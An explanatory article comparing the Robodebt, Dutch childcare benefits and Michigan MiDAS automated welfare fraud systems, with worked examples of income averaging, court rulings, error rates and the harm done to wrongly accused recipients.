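# Automated welfare fraud detection: what Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and MiDAS show

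## What do automated fraud systems do, and what happened in the three cases?

Automated welfare fraud detection uses software to find benefits paid to people who were not entitled to them, and to identify those who may have obtained them by deception. Social security was an early target for automation in many countries. Human services account for about a third of government spending in Australia, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026), and governments automate largely to work more efficiently and spend less.

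Between 2013 and 2020, three programmes of this kind did lasting harm. Australia's federal government ran Robodebt, which raised debts against current and former benefit recipients. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to check benefit applications during what became the childcare benefits scandal. The US state of Michigan ran MiDAS, which issued findings of unemployment insurance fraud. In all three cases, officials pursued very large numbers of people who had done nothing wrong or had made small mistakes.

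### Overpayment, error and fraud

Most benefits for people of working age shrink as income rises, so the agency needs to know what each claimant earned in each payment period. It usually relies on claimants to report this, which is easy for someone on a fixed salary, but few people on benefits have one. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government records for the Australian inquiry and published the main results in Austaxpolicy. Among recipients who had income, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income through a whole financial year, compared with around 5 per cent on Newstart (then the main unemployment benefit) and between 5 and 10 per cent on Parenting Payment. Of the people whose income varied, more than 80 per cent had periods when it differed from their own average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

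Suppose a shop assistant's benefit falls by 50 cents for every extra dollar of earnings. The employer's pay period straddles two benefit periods, so the assistant has to estimate earnings for the current fortnight, and reports $300 when the true figure is $380. This honest mistake makes the benefit $40 too high. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, described the same difficulty in the overview of her findings, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). She wrote that earnings were often irregular, that pay periods did not line up with the fortnights used by Centrelink, the government's benefits office, and that inaccuracies could be hard to avoid.

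The $40 is an overpayment, which is benefit money paid to someone who was not entitled to it, whatever the reason. An error is an overpayment or wrong statement that the claimant or the agency makes without intent to deceive, such as when a clerk types 13 hours of childcare as 31. Fraud means deliberately obtaining a benefit by deception, such as when someone draws unemployment benefit and conceals a full-time job. Fraud differs from error only in intent, which payment records do not show. Software can detect that two income figures differ, but somebody usually has to ask the claimant or the employer to find out why.

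Holmes heard evidence that fraud in the Australian welfare system was minuscule. Overpayments are a separate problem, and an agency that ignored them would be neglecting public money. Shortly before Michigan introduced MiDAS, the state's Auditor General found that the unemployment agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, a University of Michigan summary. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), a 2024 report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, concluded that flawed legislation had erased the difference between fraud and mistakes, and that people who made a small mistake were labelled fraudsters. The committee still recommended that the state combat genuine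 fraud.

### Matching, scoring and deciding

One of the jobs software does in fraud detection is data matching, which compares records held by two bodies, such as a benefits agency and a tax office, to find discrepancies. A discrepancy is only a reason to investigate further. Holmes found that under Robodebt, the software sometimes failed to match an employer's name across the two sets of records and counted the same earnings twice.

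A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely it is that a person or application involves error or fraud. An agency with more cases than its staff can check can rank them by score to choose which to check. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or in effect makes, without a human judging the case. Carney uses much the same definition, including systems that effectively replace an official's judgement and excluding those that only aid it.

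Australia had matched tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, selecting those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient and, where necessary, the employer. Robodebt kept the matching but treated the tax figure as enough to create a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The first plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, roughly fourteen times as many per year as staff had reviewed by hand.

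MiDAS also turned matched records into decisions, but these were more serious because they accused people of fraud rather than just billing them. The Dutch risk classification model was a scoring system that the benefits office used from 2013 to 2019 to select rent and childcare benefit applications for manual review. An official then judged each selected case. Whether that amounts to automated decision-making depends on how free the official was, in practice, to disagree with the score.

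The systems also differed in where their criteria came from. Robodebt and MiDAS each applied fixed, hand-written rules to every case. Anyone who had those rules could have predicted the results, including the wrong ones. The Dutch model learned from past applications which features tended to go with incorrect applications. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) explains that algorithms that learn from data are far less predictable than hand-written ones and tend to take on the biases in that data. It adds that hand-written rules can be biased too, and traces Robodebt's bias to the political culture in which officials devised the scheme.

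### The three cases

**Robodebt.** Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme to recover welfare overpayments, dating back to 2010–11, that arose from wrong declarations of income. Services Australia lists four official names for its successive versions, including "Online Compliance Intervention". The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink and later became Services Australia, devised the scheme, and the federal government adopted it in the May 2015 budget. The government expected a wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. After pilots in 2015, the department put the online system into full operation in September 2016 and began sending 20,000 notices a week. The scheme often relied on income averaging, which spreads income reported for a long period evenly over the shorter periods used to calculate benefits. In November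 2019 the government stopped raising debts on that basis alone, and the Federal Court declared, in a case brought by former student Deanna Amato, that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. Refunds and a class-action settlement followed. Carney, citing the Royal Commission, puts the final count at 794,000 debts against 526,000 people.

Older reports give smaller numbers. The New Daily's *Federal government to clear all Centrelink robo-debts, refund money* (May 2020) put the total at about 470,000 debts, which the government had just promised to refund or cancel. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Supplementary Submission Inquiry into Centrelinks compliance program* shows that this figure covered debts based wholly or partly on averaging. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge counted people instead of debts, and included only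 the roughly 433,000 whose debts came from averaging. A Senate committee repeated that figure in *Accountability and justice*, its 2022 report calling for a royal commission.

Officials did not know the full extent at first. The Muswellbrook Chronicle's *No clarity on how many owed back robo debt* reported that income reviews had found more than 734,000 people overpaid, that averaging had caught only "a proportion" of them, and that 750 staff were going through the files by hand to find out how many. The lower counts therefore most likely included only the debts that officials had traced to averaging by then. Some of the confusion also comes from mixing up debts and people, since the final figures show an average of one and a half debts per person. Some of the 526,000 people had been overpaid, though Holmes questioned how many of those owed enough to justify pursuing them years later.

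**MiDAS.** Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System in 2013, after a recession that had pushed state unemployment to 15.3 per cent and left the agency owing the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010. Private contractors built the system to verify eligibility and detect fraud, and the state hoped it would increase efficiency and revenue. According to Carr, the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015. The *Detroit Free Press* warned in a January 2017 headline that false cases might reach 50,000. The agency made changes in 2015 after public criticism, and the main class action ended in a settlement in January 2024.

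**The Dutch childcare benefits scandal.** The benefits office of the Dutch tax authority demanded repayment, often of very large sums, from parents whom it suspected of fraud or who had made minor mistakes in claiming help with childcare costs. The risk classification model, in use from 2013 to 2019, helped to determine whose applications officials examined, but the harsh consequences came from legislation. Some of the faults in that legislation were almost two decades old when the Dutch House of Representatives published its findings in 2024. Tens of thousands of parents suffered. The government resigned in January 2021, after a first parliamentary inquiry in 2020. Bill Shorten (2021), then an opposition politician in Australia, contrasted the resignation with the conduct of the ministers responsible for Robodebt.

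### The question, and the evidence for answering it

An institutional fear of being exploited could explain all three cases, if it led officials to set the wrong goal for the software. Because an agency has no feelings, this fear would have to be inferred from its officials' choices, such as whether they treated a missed overpayment as worse than a false accusation and whom they required to prove the facts. Some evidence supports the idea. In January 2015, a month before approving work on the Robodebt proposal, Australia's social services minister, Scott Morrison, spoke of being a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Robodebt was formally a measure against incorrect declarations, and a separate taskforce with seconded federal police dealt with fraud, but the government often presented the two together. Holmes did not regard this as a coincidence. The Dutch House of Representatives committee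 similarly described a hardened political and social climate.

The same two inquiries also document a rival motive, money. Holmes wrote of public servants eager to oblige ministers in search of savings, and the Dutch committee criticised budget cuts and "business cases" that gave agencies a financial reason to look for more fraud, even where none existed. Michigan's agency was deep in debt. Fear of being cheated and a desire to save money can lead to many of the same policies, but they should lead to different decisions about small debts. An agency that only wants savings has no reason to chase a debt that costs more to collect than it brings in, while one that is determined not to be cheated might chase it anyway. Holmes reported that nobody knew how many of the debts recovered under Robodebt were too small to cover the cost of recovery, so the evidence on this point is missing. Haste, poor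 testing and disregard for the law are also explanations, and they don't depend on anyone's attitude to claimants.

Investigators saw more evidence in Australia than in the other two cases, so the question can be settled most fully there. The government established the Royal Commission on 18 August 2022 under the Royal Commissions Act 1902. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* summarises the commission's remit as finding out who created the scheme, how and why they did so, how officials handled concerns and complaints, and what the scheme's human effects and economic costs were. Commissioner Holmes could demand evidence, and issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents. The Commonwealth handed over more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses appeared in 303 hours of hearings. Holmes could refer individuals for prosecution but could not punish them.

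The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* acknowledges that the inquiry was an election commitment of the Labor government that had replaced the coalition responsible for Robodebt. That is a reason to check Holmes's judgements about motive against the emails and briefs she quotes. Her conclusion that the debts were unlawful doesn't need the same check, because the Commonwealth had already admitted before the Federal Court of Australia that it lacked a proper legal basis for them.

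The Dutch parliament investigated twice. In 2020 a committee conducted a parliamentary interrogation, a short form of inquiry with witnesses under oath. Its report, *Unprecedented injustice*, established what had happened to the parents. To learn how it could have happened, the House of Representatives set up a full parliamentary inquiry in February 2022, its strongest means of scrutinising the government. Witnesses, including ministers, had to appear and could be prosecuted for perjury. The inquiry committee held 40 public hearings in September and October 2023. All eight members drafted the conclusions, but five left after an election, and the remaining three presented the report in February 2024. The committee also criticised parliament itself, because MPs had pushed for tough fraud policy and passed poor laws.

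The record for Michigan consists of state audits and lawsuits, mainly the class action *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which went through the state courts from 2015. Auditors check whether an agency is doing its job properly and judges rule on the claims before them, but neither has to find out why officials wanted the system. There is therefore less evidence about officials' motives in Michigan than in Australia or the Netherlands.

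## How did Robodebt turn average income into debts?

Robodebt compared two records that covered different lengths of time. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight, and Centrelink worked out each payment from those reports. Employers reported each worker's pay to the Australian Taxation Office as a total for the July-to-June financial year, or for a stated part of it. By law, benefits depended on fortnightly income, which the tax office's totals did not show. The scheme used income averaging to estimate it from those totals.

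### From tax record to debt notice

The Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) describes the procedure in the version of the scheme that the department ran from February 2017. Lawyers for both sides agreed on this description when Deanna Amato sued the government in 2019.

The department first obtained employers' figures for a past financial year and added up each recipient's earnings from the employers they worked for while on benefit. It then multiplied that total by the share of the year the person had spent on benefit, so for someone who had claimed for three months, it counted a quarter of the year's pay. If the result differed from the income the person had reported, the department recorded a discrepancy. Because this first comparison already spread earnings evenly across the year, someone who had earned everything before or after claiming could show a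 large discrepancy despite reporting their income correctly.

The department then sent the recipient a letter listing the employment dates and earnings figures it had received from the tax office. The letter asked the recipient to confirm or correct them, and warned that the department might otherwise apply them to the recipient's record. The department contacted former recipients at the last postal address it had for them, or through an online government account that they might no longer check. In the overview that Tasmanian Times reprinted, Holmes found that the staff who set up the system had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online.

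On the website, recipients could accept the tax office's figure or correct it with payslips and bank statements. Nobody explained the risk of accepting it. Many people saw their employer's name and the right total for the year, and confirmed both. The department then averaged the total and raised a debt, so a truthful answer could have the same result as no answer. Correcting the figure was often hard. The debts went back as far as five years, but the department's website had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or would not help, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know that they had been on benefits.

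If the recipient sent nothing, or nothing that officials accepted, the department spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had stated. It replaced the recipient's reported income with the result, recalculated the benefit for each fortnight, added up the differences and demanded the sum. It did not explain the calculation in its notices. Averaging was the usual outcome, although officials later defended it as a last resort. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those subject to the online system.

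Officials could add a 10 per cent penalty, called a recovery fee. They then deducted the money from current recipients' benefits or required former recipients to agree to a repayment plan, and they referred people to private debt collectors if they did not respond. They could also seize tax refunds. For a former recipient, the debt could be as small as $20, provided that 28 days had passed since the notice and there was no repayment plan. The department sent a warning to the person's last known address and gave their details to the tax office. The process was then largely automatic. When the person filed a tax return, the two agencies' computers exchanged messages and the tax office withheld the refund, up to the amount of the debt.

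### Which human steps disappeared, and when

The most important step in the earlier manual reviews was asking employers for payroll records, because these contained the fortnightly figures that the tax records lacked. Officers sometimes used averages too, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

| Period | Who looked for fortnightly earnings | If the recipient did not reply |
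|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | A compliance officer, from the file, the recipient and the employer | The officer could require pay records from the employer |
| 2015 pilot and manual programme | The recipient | Staff raised a debt from tax office data |
| Online system, from July 2016 | The recipient, on a website | Software raised a debt from averaged data |
| Revised version, from February 2017 | The recipient; an officer also checked existing records and telephoned | The officer raised a debt from averaged data |

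The department therefore stopped asking employers in 2015, while staff still handled the cases. The online system then removed staff from most cases, first in a limited release and then nationwide from September 2016. The change in the rules about evidence had made the debts unreliable before automation multiplied their number.

The 2017 version brought people back into the process without making the results much better. The department sent its first letter by registered post and assigned an officer to the case if the recipient did not respond within 28 days of delivery. Under the department's instructions, the officer calculated a provisional debt. If it exceeded $50, the officer searched the department's records for an explanation and tried twice to telephone the person. The officer could not rely on the income the person had originally reported, which was the only evidence about the right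 fortnights, unless the person could verify it in conversation. If nobody answered the telephone, the officer had to treat the average as accurate enough to establish a debt. A further version, which began in about November 2018, still used averages.

### A false debt, worked through

Suppose someone is out of work from July to December 2011 and receives Newstart for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. In January the person starts a job at $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and works for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year. The employer reports $26,000 to the tax office and lists the whole financial year as the period of employment, which the reporting rules allowed. That averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights.

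At that time a Newstart recipient could earn $62 a fortnight without losing any benefit. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between $62 and $250, and by 60 cents for each dollar above $250. An income of $1,000 would therefore have reduced it by:

(250 − 62) × 0.50 + (1,000 − 250) × 0.60 = 94 + 450 = $544

A single adult received about $480 a fortnight, so a reduction of $544 cancels the whole payment. (This ignores a credit that let recipients keep more of their first earnings.) On the averaged figures, the person was entitled to nothing in any of the 13 fortnights and has to repay 13 × $480, or $6,240. The penalty adds $624, for a total of $6,864, even though the person was not overpaid at all. Averaging also understates the person's income in the second half of the year, but this doesn't reduce the debt, because the person received no benefit then.

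Whether a debt arises depends on the employment dates the employer reported. If the employer had given January as the starting date, the department would have spread the $26,000 over the 13 fortnights of actual work. None of those fortnights overlapped with the claim, so there would have been no debt.

Averaging gives the right income for each fortnight only if the person earned the same amount every fortnight for exactly the period the employer stated. Take a second person who works all year for $1,000 a fortnight, draws Newstart from July to December and reports no earnings. This person owes $6,240, all the Newstart they received, and averaging calculates that debt correctly. But the tax office holds the same record for both people, $26,000 from one employer over one year, so the record cannot show that the first person owes nothing.

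Averaging uneven earnings can still produce the right total by luck, if overestimates in some fortnights cancel underestimates in others. This happens when someone is on benefit throughout the period and each fortnight's pay falls within the same band of the income test. Officials would have needed the fortnightly figures to identify such a case, and those figures would have made averaging unnecessary.

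### Deanna Amato's debt

Amato worked at a Melbourne café and began full-time study in February 2012. From April she received Austudy, a payment for students aged 25 or older, and reported her café earnings for each fortnight. She later told the Royal Commission, in testimony quoted by The Conversation, that she had worked full-time in the first half of the financial year and then stopped working full-time to study.

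The tax office's record showed $24,811 from the café for the whole year. The department divided this by 366 days to get $67.79 a day, and multiplied by 14 to get $949.05 a fortnight. It replaced everything she had reported between 21 March and 26 June 2012 with that amount, and concluded in February 2018 that she had received $2,924.28 too much. The officer had calculated a provisional debt one morning, left two telephone messages, and confirmed the debt before noon the next day. The department added a penalty of $291.10 and demanded $3,215.38.

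Amato knew nothing about it because the letters went to an address she had left in 2014. She no longer received benefits, so she had no duty to tell Centrelink that she had moved. In September 2018 the government took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. She updated her address ten days later, but the department did not resend the letters, and she found out only when her accountant told her in January 2019. After she telephoned, an officer noticed that the department had charged her for a fortnight in which it had paid her nothing. The department corrected that mistake, averaged the same figures again and reduced the bill to $2,754.82, including the penalty.

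She filed her case in June 2019. The following month, after 18 months of demands and collection, the department used its legal powers to ask the café and her bank for records, and both replied within two weeks. The records showed that she had been overpaid by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid by $486.64 across two others. The department cancelled the debt, waived the $1.48 and returned her money.

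### Why the debts were unlawful

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a benefit payment becomes a debt "if, and only if" the law expressly makes it one, as it does when the recipient was not entitled to the money. Entitlement to payments such as Austudy and Newstart depended on what the person earned each fortnight. In Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), Amato's lawyers argued that an annual total is evidence about the wrong period. They said it could support a conclusion about a given fortnight only if other evidence showed that earnings were steady, and that the department had not looked for such evidence. They added that the Act lets officials spread income over longer periods in certain listed situations, which suggests that Parliament did not mean to allow it in others.

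Their other main objection concerned the burden of proof, the duty to prove a disputed fact. The Act required the department to have grounds for a debt before demanding payment. Robodebt in effect required recipients to prove that they had been entitled to money they had received years earlier. The department's defenders replied that averaging was the best evidence available when a recipient failed to provide anything better. But the department could compel employers and banks to hand over records, as it eventually did for Amato. The department did need a way to recover real overpayments from people who ignored its letters, but an annual figure does not show what someone earned each fortnight, and many of those who did not reply had never seen a letter.

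The penalty was even harder to defend, because the law allowed one only if the person had failed to provide income information that the law required, or had knowingly or recklessly given false information. The department's letters told people "You need to tell us", but Holmes found that officials had not issued them under any of the legal powers to demand information. Officials nevertheless penalised people simply for not responding, without investigating whether they were at fault or establishing that they had been overpaid.

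Before the hearing, on 25 November 2019, the government conceded that the averaged debt, the penalty and the seizure of the refund were all unlawful, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). Two days later Justice Jennifer Davies made orders with both sides' consent. She declared that the demand for payment was not valid, because the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied anyone that Amato owed the alleged amount. Carney notes that decisions made without evidence capable of proving a debt are legally irrational. Davies also found that the notice used to take the refund was "not a lawfully issued notice", as quoted in Mondaq's *Robodebt, a government automated debt recovery system, is unlawful, Federal Court rules*. Amato received $92 in interest.

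The parties had agreed on the outcome, so no judge heard the government defend averaging, and the orders formally dealt with a single debt. The Federal Court of Australia stated the principle more generally in 2021, when it approved a settlement of the class action. It declared a debt invalid if officials had replaced a person's reported fortnightly income with an average based solely on tax office data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount. Some people who received letters may nonetheless have been overpaid. The judge, Bernard Murphy, thought that about 202,000 members of the class action had weak claims, because the department had calculated their debts mainly from payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied.

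### How many recipients had steady earnings?

Averaging would have done less damage if most recipients had earned the same amount every fortnight. The Royal Commission asked Peter Whiteford to test whether they had. He used Department of Social Services records for 2010–11 to 2018–19. The payments he studied accounted for around 91 per cent of the people whose income the government reviewed between 2016 and 2019.

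As the first section described, at most about one in ten recipients with income had a stable amount through a financial year. Whiteford reported in The Conversation that more than 90 per cent of those with variable incomes had periods when their income was over $100 a fortnight above or below their average. In the example above, a $100 error in the upper band of the income test would change the benefit by $60.

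Averaging fails most badly when people claim for only part of a year, as many did. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015–16, and the payment had about 500,000 entries and 325,000 exits during the year. Students were especially likely to be affected because the academic year begins halfway through the tax year. Someone who left a job to study, as Amato did, would have high earnings in one half of the tax year and low earnings in the other.

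These figures describe recipients with earnings in general, so they do not show what share of Robodebt's debts were wrong. The people the scheme selected probably had less regular incomes. When recipients had reported their earnings correctly, averaging often produced a false discrepancy for those with irregular shifts but normally produced none for those with a steady wage.

These problems were easy to see, and the government had the data to check for them before it sent the first letter. Whiteford points out that Parliament had changed social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work, and that around 53 per cent of casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. When he wrote about averaging in 2017, he found it hard to believe that Centrelink was calculating debts this way.

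### What the debts did to recipients

Within months of the national launch, newspapers and social media were full of accounts of wrong debts. Holmes describes families who received a demand at Christmas while already struggling to pay their bills, and people who first learned of a debt when a collector contacted them. Those who could disprove a debt still had to spend time and effort doing so, under considerable stress. Others paid money they did not owe because they lacked the records or were in no state to argue. Even people who had been overpaid could not get a clear answer about how much they owed or why.

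Some of the harm came from the accusation itself. When the Federal Court of Australia considered the 2021 settlement, 680 people had filed objections to it. Justice Murphy wrote that many of them described shame and hurt at being wrongly branded welfare cheats, along with financial hardship and anxiety, and that some had contemplated suicide. The objections show that recipients took a letter about a discrepancy as an accusation of dishonesty, but objectors are not a representative sample, so we can't tell from them how common such experiences were.

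The Royal Commission found that the scheme resulted in at least three known suicides, according to BBC's *Robodebt*, and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". Rhys Cauzzo, who was 28, died in January 2017. In the weeks before his death, debt collectors sent him six letters, phoned him 13 times and sent him text messages about a $17,000 debt, The New Daily (2023) reported from the commission's findings. The government later reduced the debt to zero. Jarrad Madgwick, who was 22, died in 2019. Riotact reported that he was applying for Newstart when he learned of a debt of almost $2,000, and that his mother told the commission he was very distressed and believed he would receive no benefit because of it.

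Suicide rarely has a single cause, and no count exists of the deaths to which the debts contributed. Suicide Prevention Australia's *Media statement Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* said the scheme contributed to immense distress and hardship that worsened the risk factors for suicide. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judge referred to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt. His orders allowed compensation claims from people close to someone who died, if the debt had materially contributed to the death and the bereaved person had developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result.

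## How did MiDAS turn discrepancies into findings of fraud?

Like Robodebt, MiDAS began by comparing what claimants had told the benefits agency with what employers had told it, but a discrepancy could lead to a fraud penalty of up to four times the overpayment. Five claimants later sued the system's contractors and several agency officials. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system worked, based on contracts, testimony and the claimants' files. An earlier opinion in the same lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, took its facts from the claimants' complaint, so details that appear only in that opinion are allegations.

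### From a discrepancy to a seized tax refund

The agency wrote MiDAS's rules as "logic trees", which specified what followed from each answer or missing answer, and the software company FAST Enterprises coded them. A case usually started when an employer's wage record differed from what a claimant had reported while on benefit. It could also start when a former employer protested that the claimant had resigned, which normally rules out unemployment benefit. Many of the claims were old. When MiDAS went live in October 2013, it searched the previous six years, according to Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017), so some people had to account for weeks as far back as 2007.

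MiDAS then issued a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence got an email telling them to check their online account, and had 10 days to answer. Everyone else received the form by post and had 14 days. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five claimants, said the email was generic and gave no sign that anything important was waiting. According to the complaint, the system also sometimes failed to send the questionnaire, or put it in online accounts that people had stopped using. Someone who had been back at work for two years had little reason to log in to a benefits website, and the agency did not check whether old postal addresses were still correct.

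If the deadline passed without an answer, the software recorded, usually at night, that the claimant had deliberately lied or hidden information to get benefits. It then produced three documents. The first gave the reason for the overpayment, for example that the claimant had resigned. The second accused the claimant of misleading the agency and stopped any current benefits. These two had the same title and form number, and neither explained why the agency thought the claimant had acted on purpose. The third listed the overpayments and added a penalty of twice the overpayment, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more. In Cahoo's case, the agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

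Claimants had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. The notices did not mention that claimants could appeal later if they had a good reason, such as never having received the notice. After 30 days, MiDAS sent a letter demanding repayment of the benefits, plus the penalty and interest. The Michigan AFL-CIO, a union federation, put the interest at 12 per cent in *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI "Robofraud" & Veterans Home*. If the person did not pay, the system instructed the federal and state tax authorities to hand over any tax refund. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages. WDET reported in *Levin* (2016) that federal officials counted nearly 30,000 people flagged for fraud and $57 million in penalties for 2014 and 2015 alone.

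### Where the agency presumed intent

Fraud requires intent, but the court found that MiDAS had no programming that could determine a claimant's intent. The rules presumed intent when a claimant missed the deadline. They also presumed it when a claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers on the questionnaire, which produced a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant had also stated that the false information was not intentional. One such answer was "I needed the money", according to an article that the Sugar Law Center, a Detroit legal group, reposted as *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well*.

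An older version of the questionnaire had given claimants facts about the allegation and warned them that the agency would treat silence as fraud, but the new version did neither. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised the agency, had suggested cutting the questions and answers that led to a finding of no fraud, including a question about whether the overpayment was a mistake. It had also recommended telling claimants plainly that the form concerned fraud and how much money was at stake, but the agency left those explanations out and used answers that the software could process easily.

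The agency needed a way to handle people who didn't answer its letters, since someone who has cheated has a good reason not to reply. But people who had made an honest mistake or had never seen the questionnaire also failed to reply. The agency could have recorded an overpayment in all these cases and alleged fraud only in those that someone had investigated.

Replying to the questionnaires did not always prevent a finding of fraud. Hyon Pak, another of the five, answered three paper questionnaires in September 2012 and ignored two more that he thought were duplicates. More than two years later, a staff member typed his old answers into MiDAS. The system closed the cases about four hours later, and the agency issued four findings of fraud the same day. Pak said he learned of them in 2016, when the agency took his tax refund. The agency eventually reversed them after allowing him a late appeal.

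Staff who decided cases themselves applied the same logic trees. FAST and CSG argued that the five claimants could not complain of automation because human examiners had judged most of them. Some of the files suggest otherwise. In Kristen Mendyk's, the word "batch", which marked a change made by the software, appears beside each step of the decision, and the steps took seconds, between 8 pm and 1 am. Michelle Davison's file, by contrast, has employees' names beside almost every entry. The agency had posted her questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and its first decision came back undelivered. After she gave a new address, the agency sent a fraud finding there but never resent the questionnaire. She won a late appeal in 2017. The judge, David Lawson, treated all five findings as automatic because the rules compelled the result whether staff or software applied them.

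### Averaged wages and missing records

Michigan calculated benefits by the week, but employers often reported wages by the quarter. CSG had recommended averaging when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. According to the complaint, the resulting formula, known as income spreading, divided a quarter's wages evenly among its weeks, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. Robodebt averaged income in the same way, over a year instead of a quarter, but in Michigan the averaging could lead to an accusation of fraud as well as a debt.

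Khadija Cole's case shows how the sums grew. A notice in February 2015 stated that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014, and that each week's benefit was $362 too high. Over 13 weeks that came to:

13 × $362 = $4,706

The penalty was four times as much, $18,824. Cole argued that the identical weekly figures were evidence of averaging. She later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her case doesn't prove that averaging led to a fraud finding against an innocent person. The U.S. Department of Labor later told states in *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights* that they generally may not divide a quarter's wages among weeks unless they have enough information to assign the wages correctly.

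MiDAS could also find fraud when claimants averaged their own income. Northern Express described a woman who was paid every two weeks and reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, so the figures did not match, and MiDAS issued a finding of fraud. She had received $2,000 in benefits, and the state demanded $9,000.

Some accusations arose because the software could not read the agency's own records. The *Detroit Free Press* obtained internal documents and appeal decisions for a report that appears in Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had correctly reported in August 2013 that he had quit his job, and the agency had refused him benefits for that reason. MiDAS accused him of fraud anyway. At the hearing in April 2014,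 the agency's representative conceded that he had not committed fraud, and the judge blamed a "glitch" in the new system. In another case, Nathan Gazza had faxed a form to the agency, but the judge found that nobody had processed it because MiDAS could not read the separate archive where staff kept scanned documents. Claimants who replied could therefore be treated as if they had not. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had a problem transferring data from its 30-year-old mainframe.

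### What the 93 per cent figure counted

MiDAS is best known for being wrong 93 per cent of the time, a figure from a review that the agency conducted in 2016 with oversight from the federal Labor Department. The complaint in the *Cahoo* lawsuit attributes the figure to the state's Auditor General, probably through confusion with a similar one in an audit. In February 2016 the Auditor General had reported that judges upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that claimants appealed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program* adds that judges reversed or dismissed 64 per cent and sent 22 per cent back to the agency. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so that result is weak evidence about the findings nobody contested. Judges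 also upheld only 21 per cent of the agency's other decisions.

Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS produced 53,633 fraud findings on its own between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency reviewed 22,427 of them, or 42 per cent, and decided that 20,965 were not fraud. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, pressed the agency to review the more than 31,000 that remained.

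The review finished in August 2017. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, and separates those the computer made alone from those it passed to an investigator.

| Who checked the findings | Which findings | Share not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative law judges (published February 2016) | Those that claimants appealed | 92% |
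| The agency (2016) | 22,427 made by computer alone | 93% |
| The agency (August 2017) | 40,195 made by computer alone | 85% |
| The agency (August 2017) | 22,589 passed to an investigator | 44% |

MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the agency overturned 43,928 findings in total, 70 per cent of those it reviewed. This is the best available estimate of how often MiDAS and the staff who worked with it were wrong. For findings by the computer alone, 85 per cent is a better estimate than 93 per cent because it covers almost twice as many cases. The agency did not explain why the number of findings reviewed had grown from 53,633, or why it now counted so many more as fully automated.

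In these reviews, a finding was "wrong" if the agency could not support the accusation of fraud, even if the person still owed money. The agency reported that in most of the reversals the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to defraud anyone, and that in others the quarterly wages reported by the employer had not been earned during the weeks on benefit. The agency had reasons to defend its earlier decisions, which could have kept the error rate down. But it also reversed findings based on averaged wages whenever the employer failed to supply weekly figures, so it probably cleared some people who had committed fraud.

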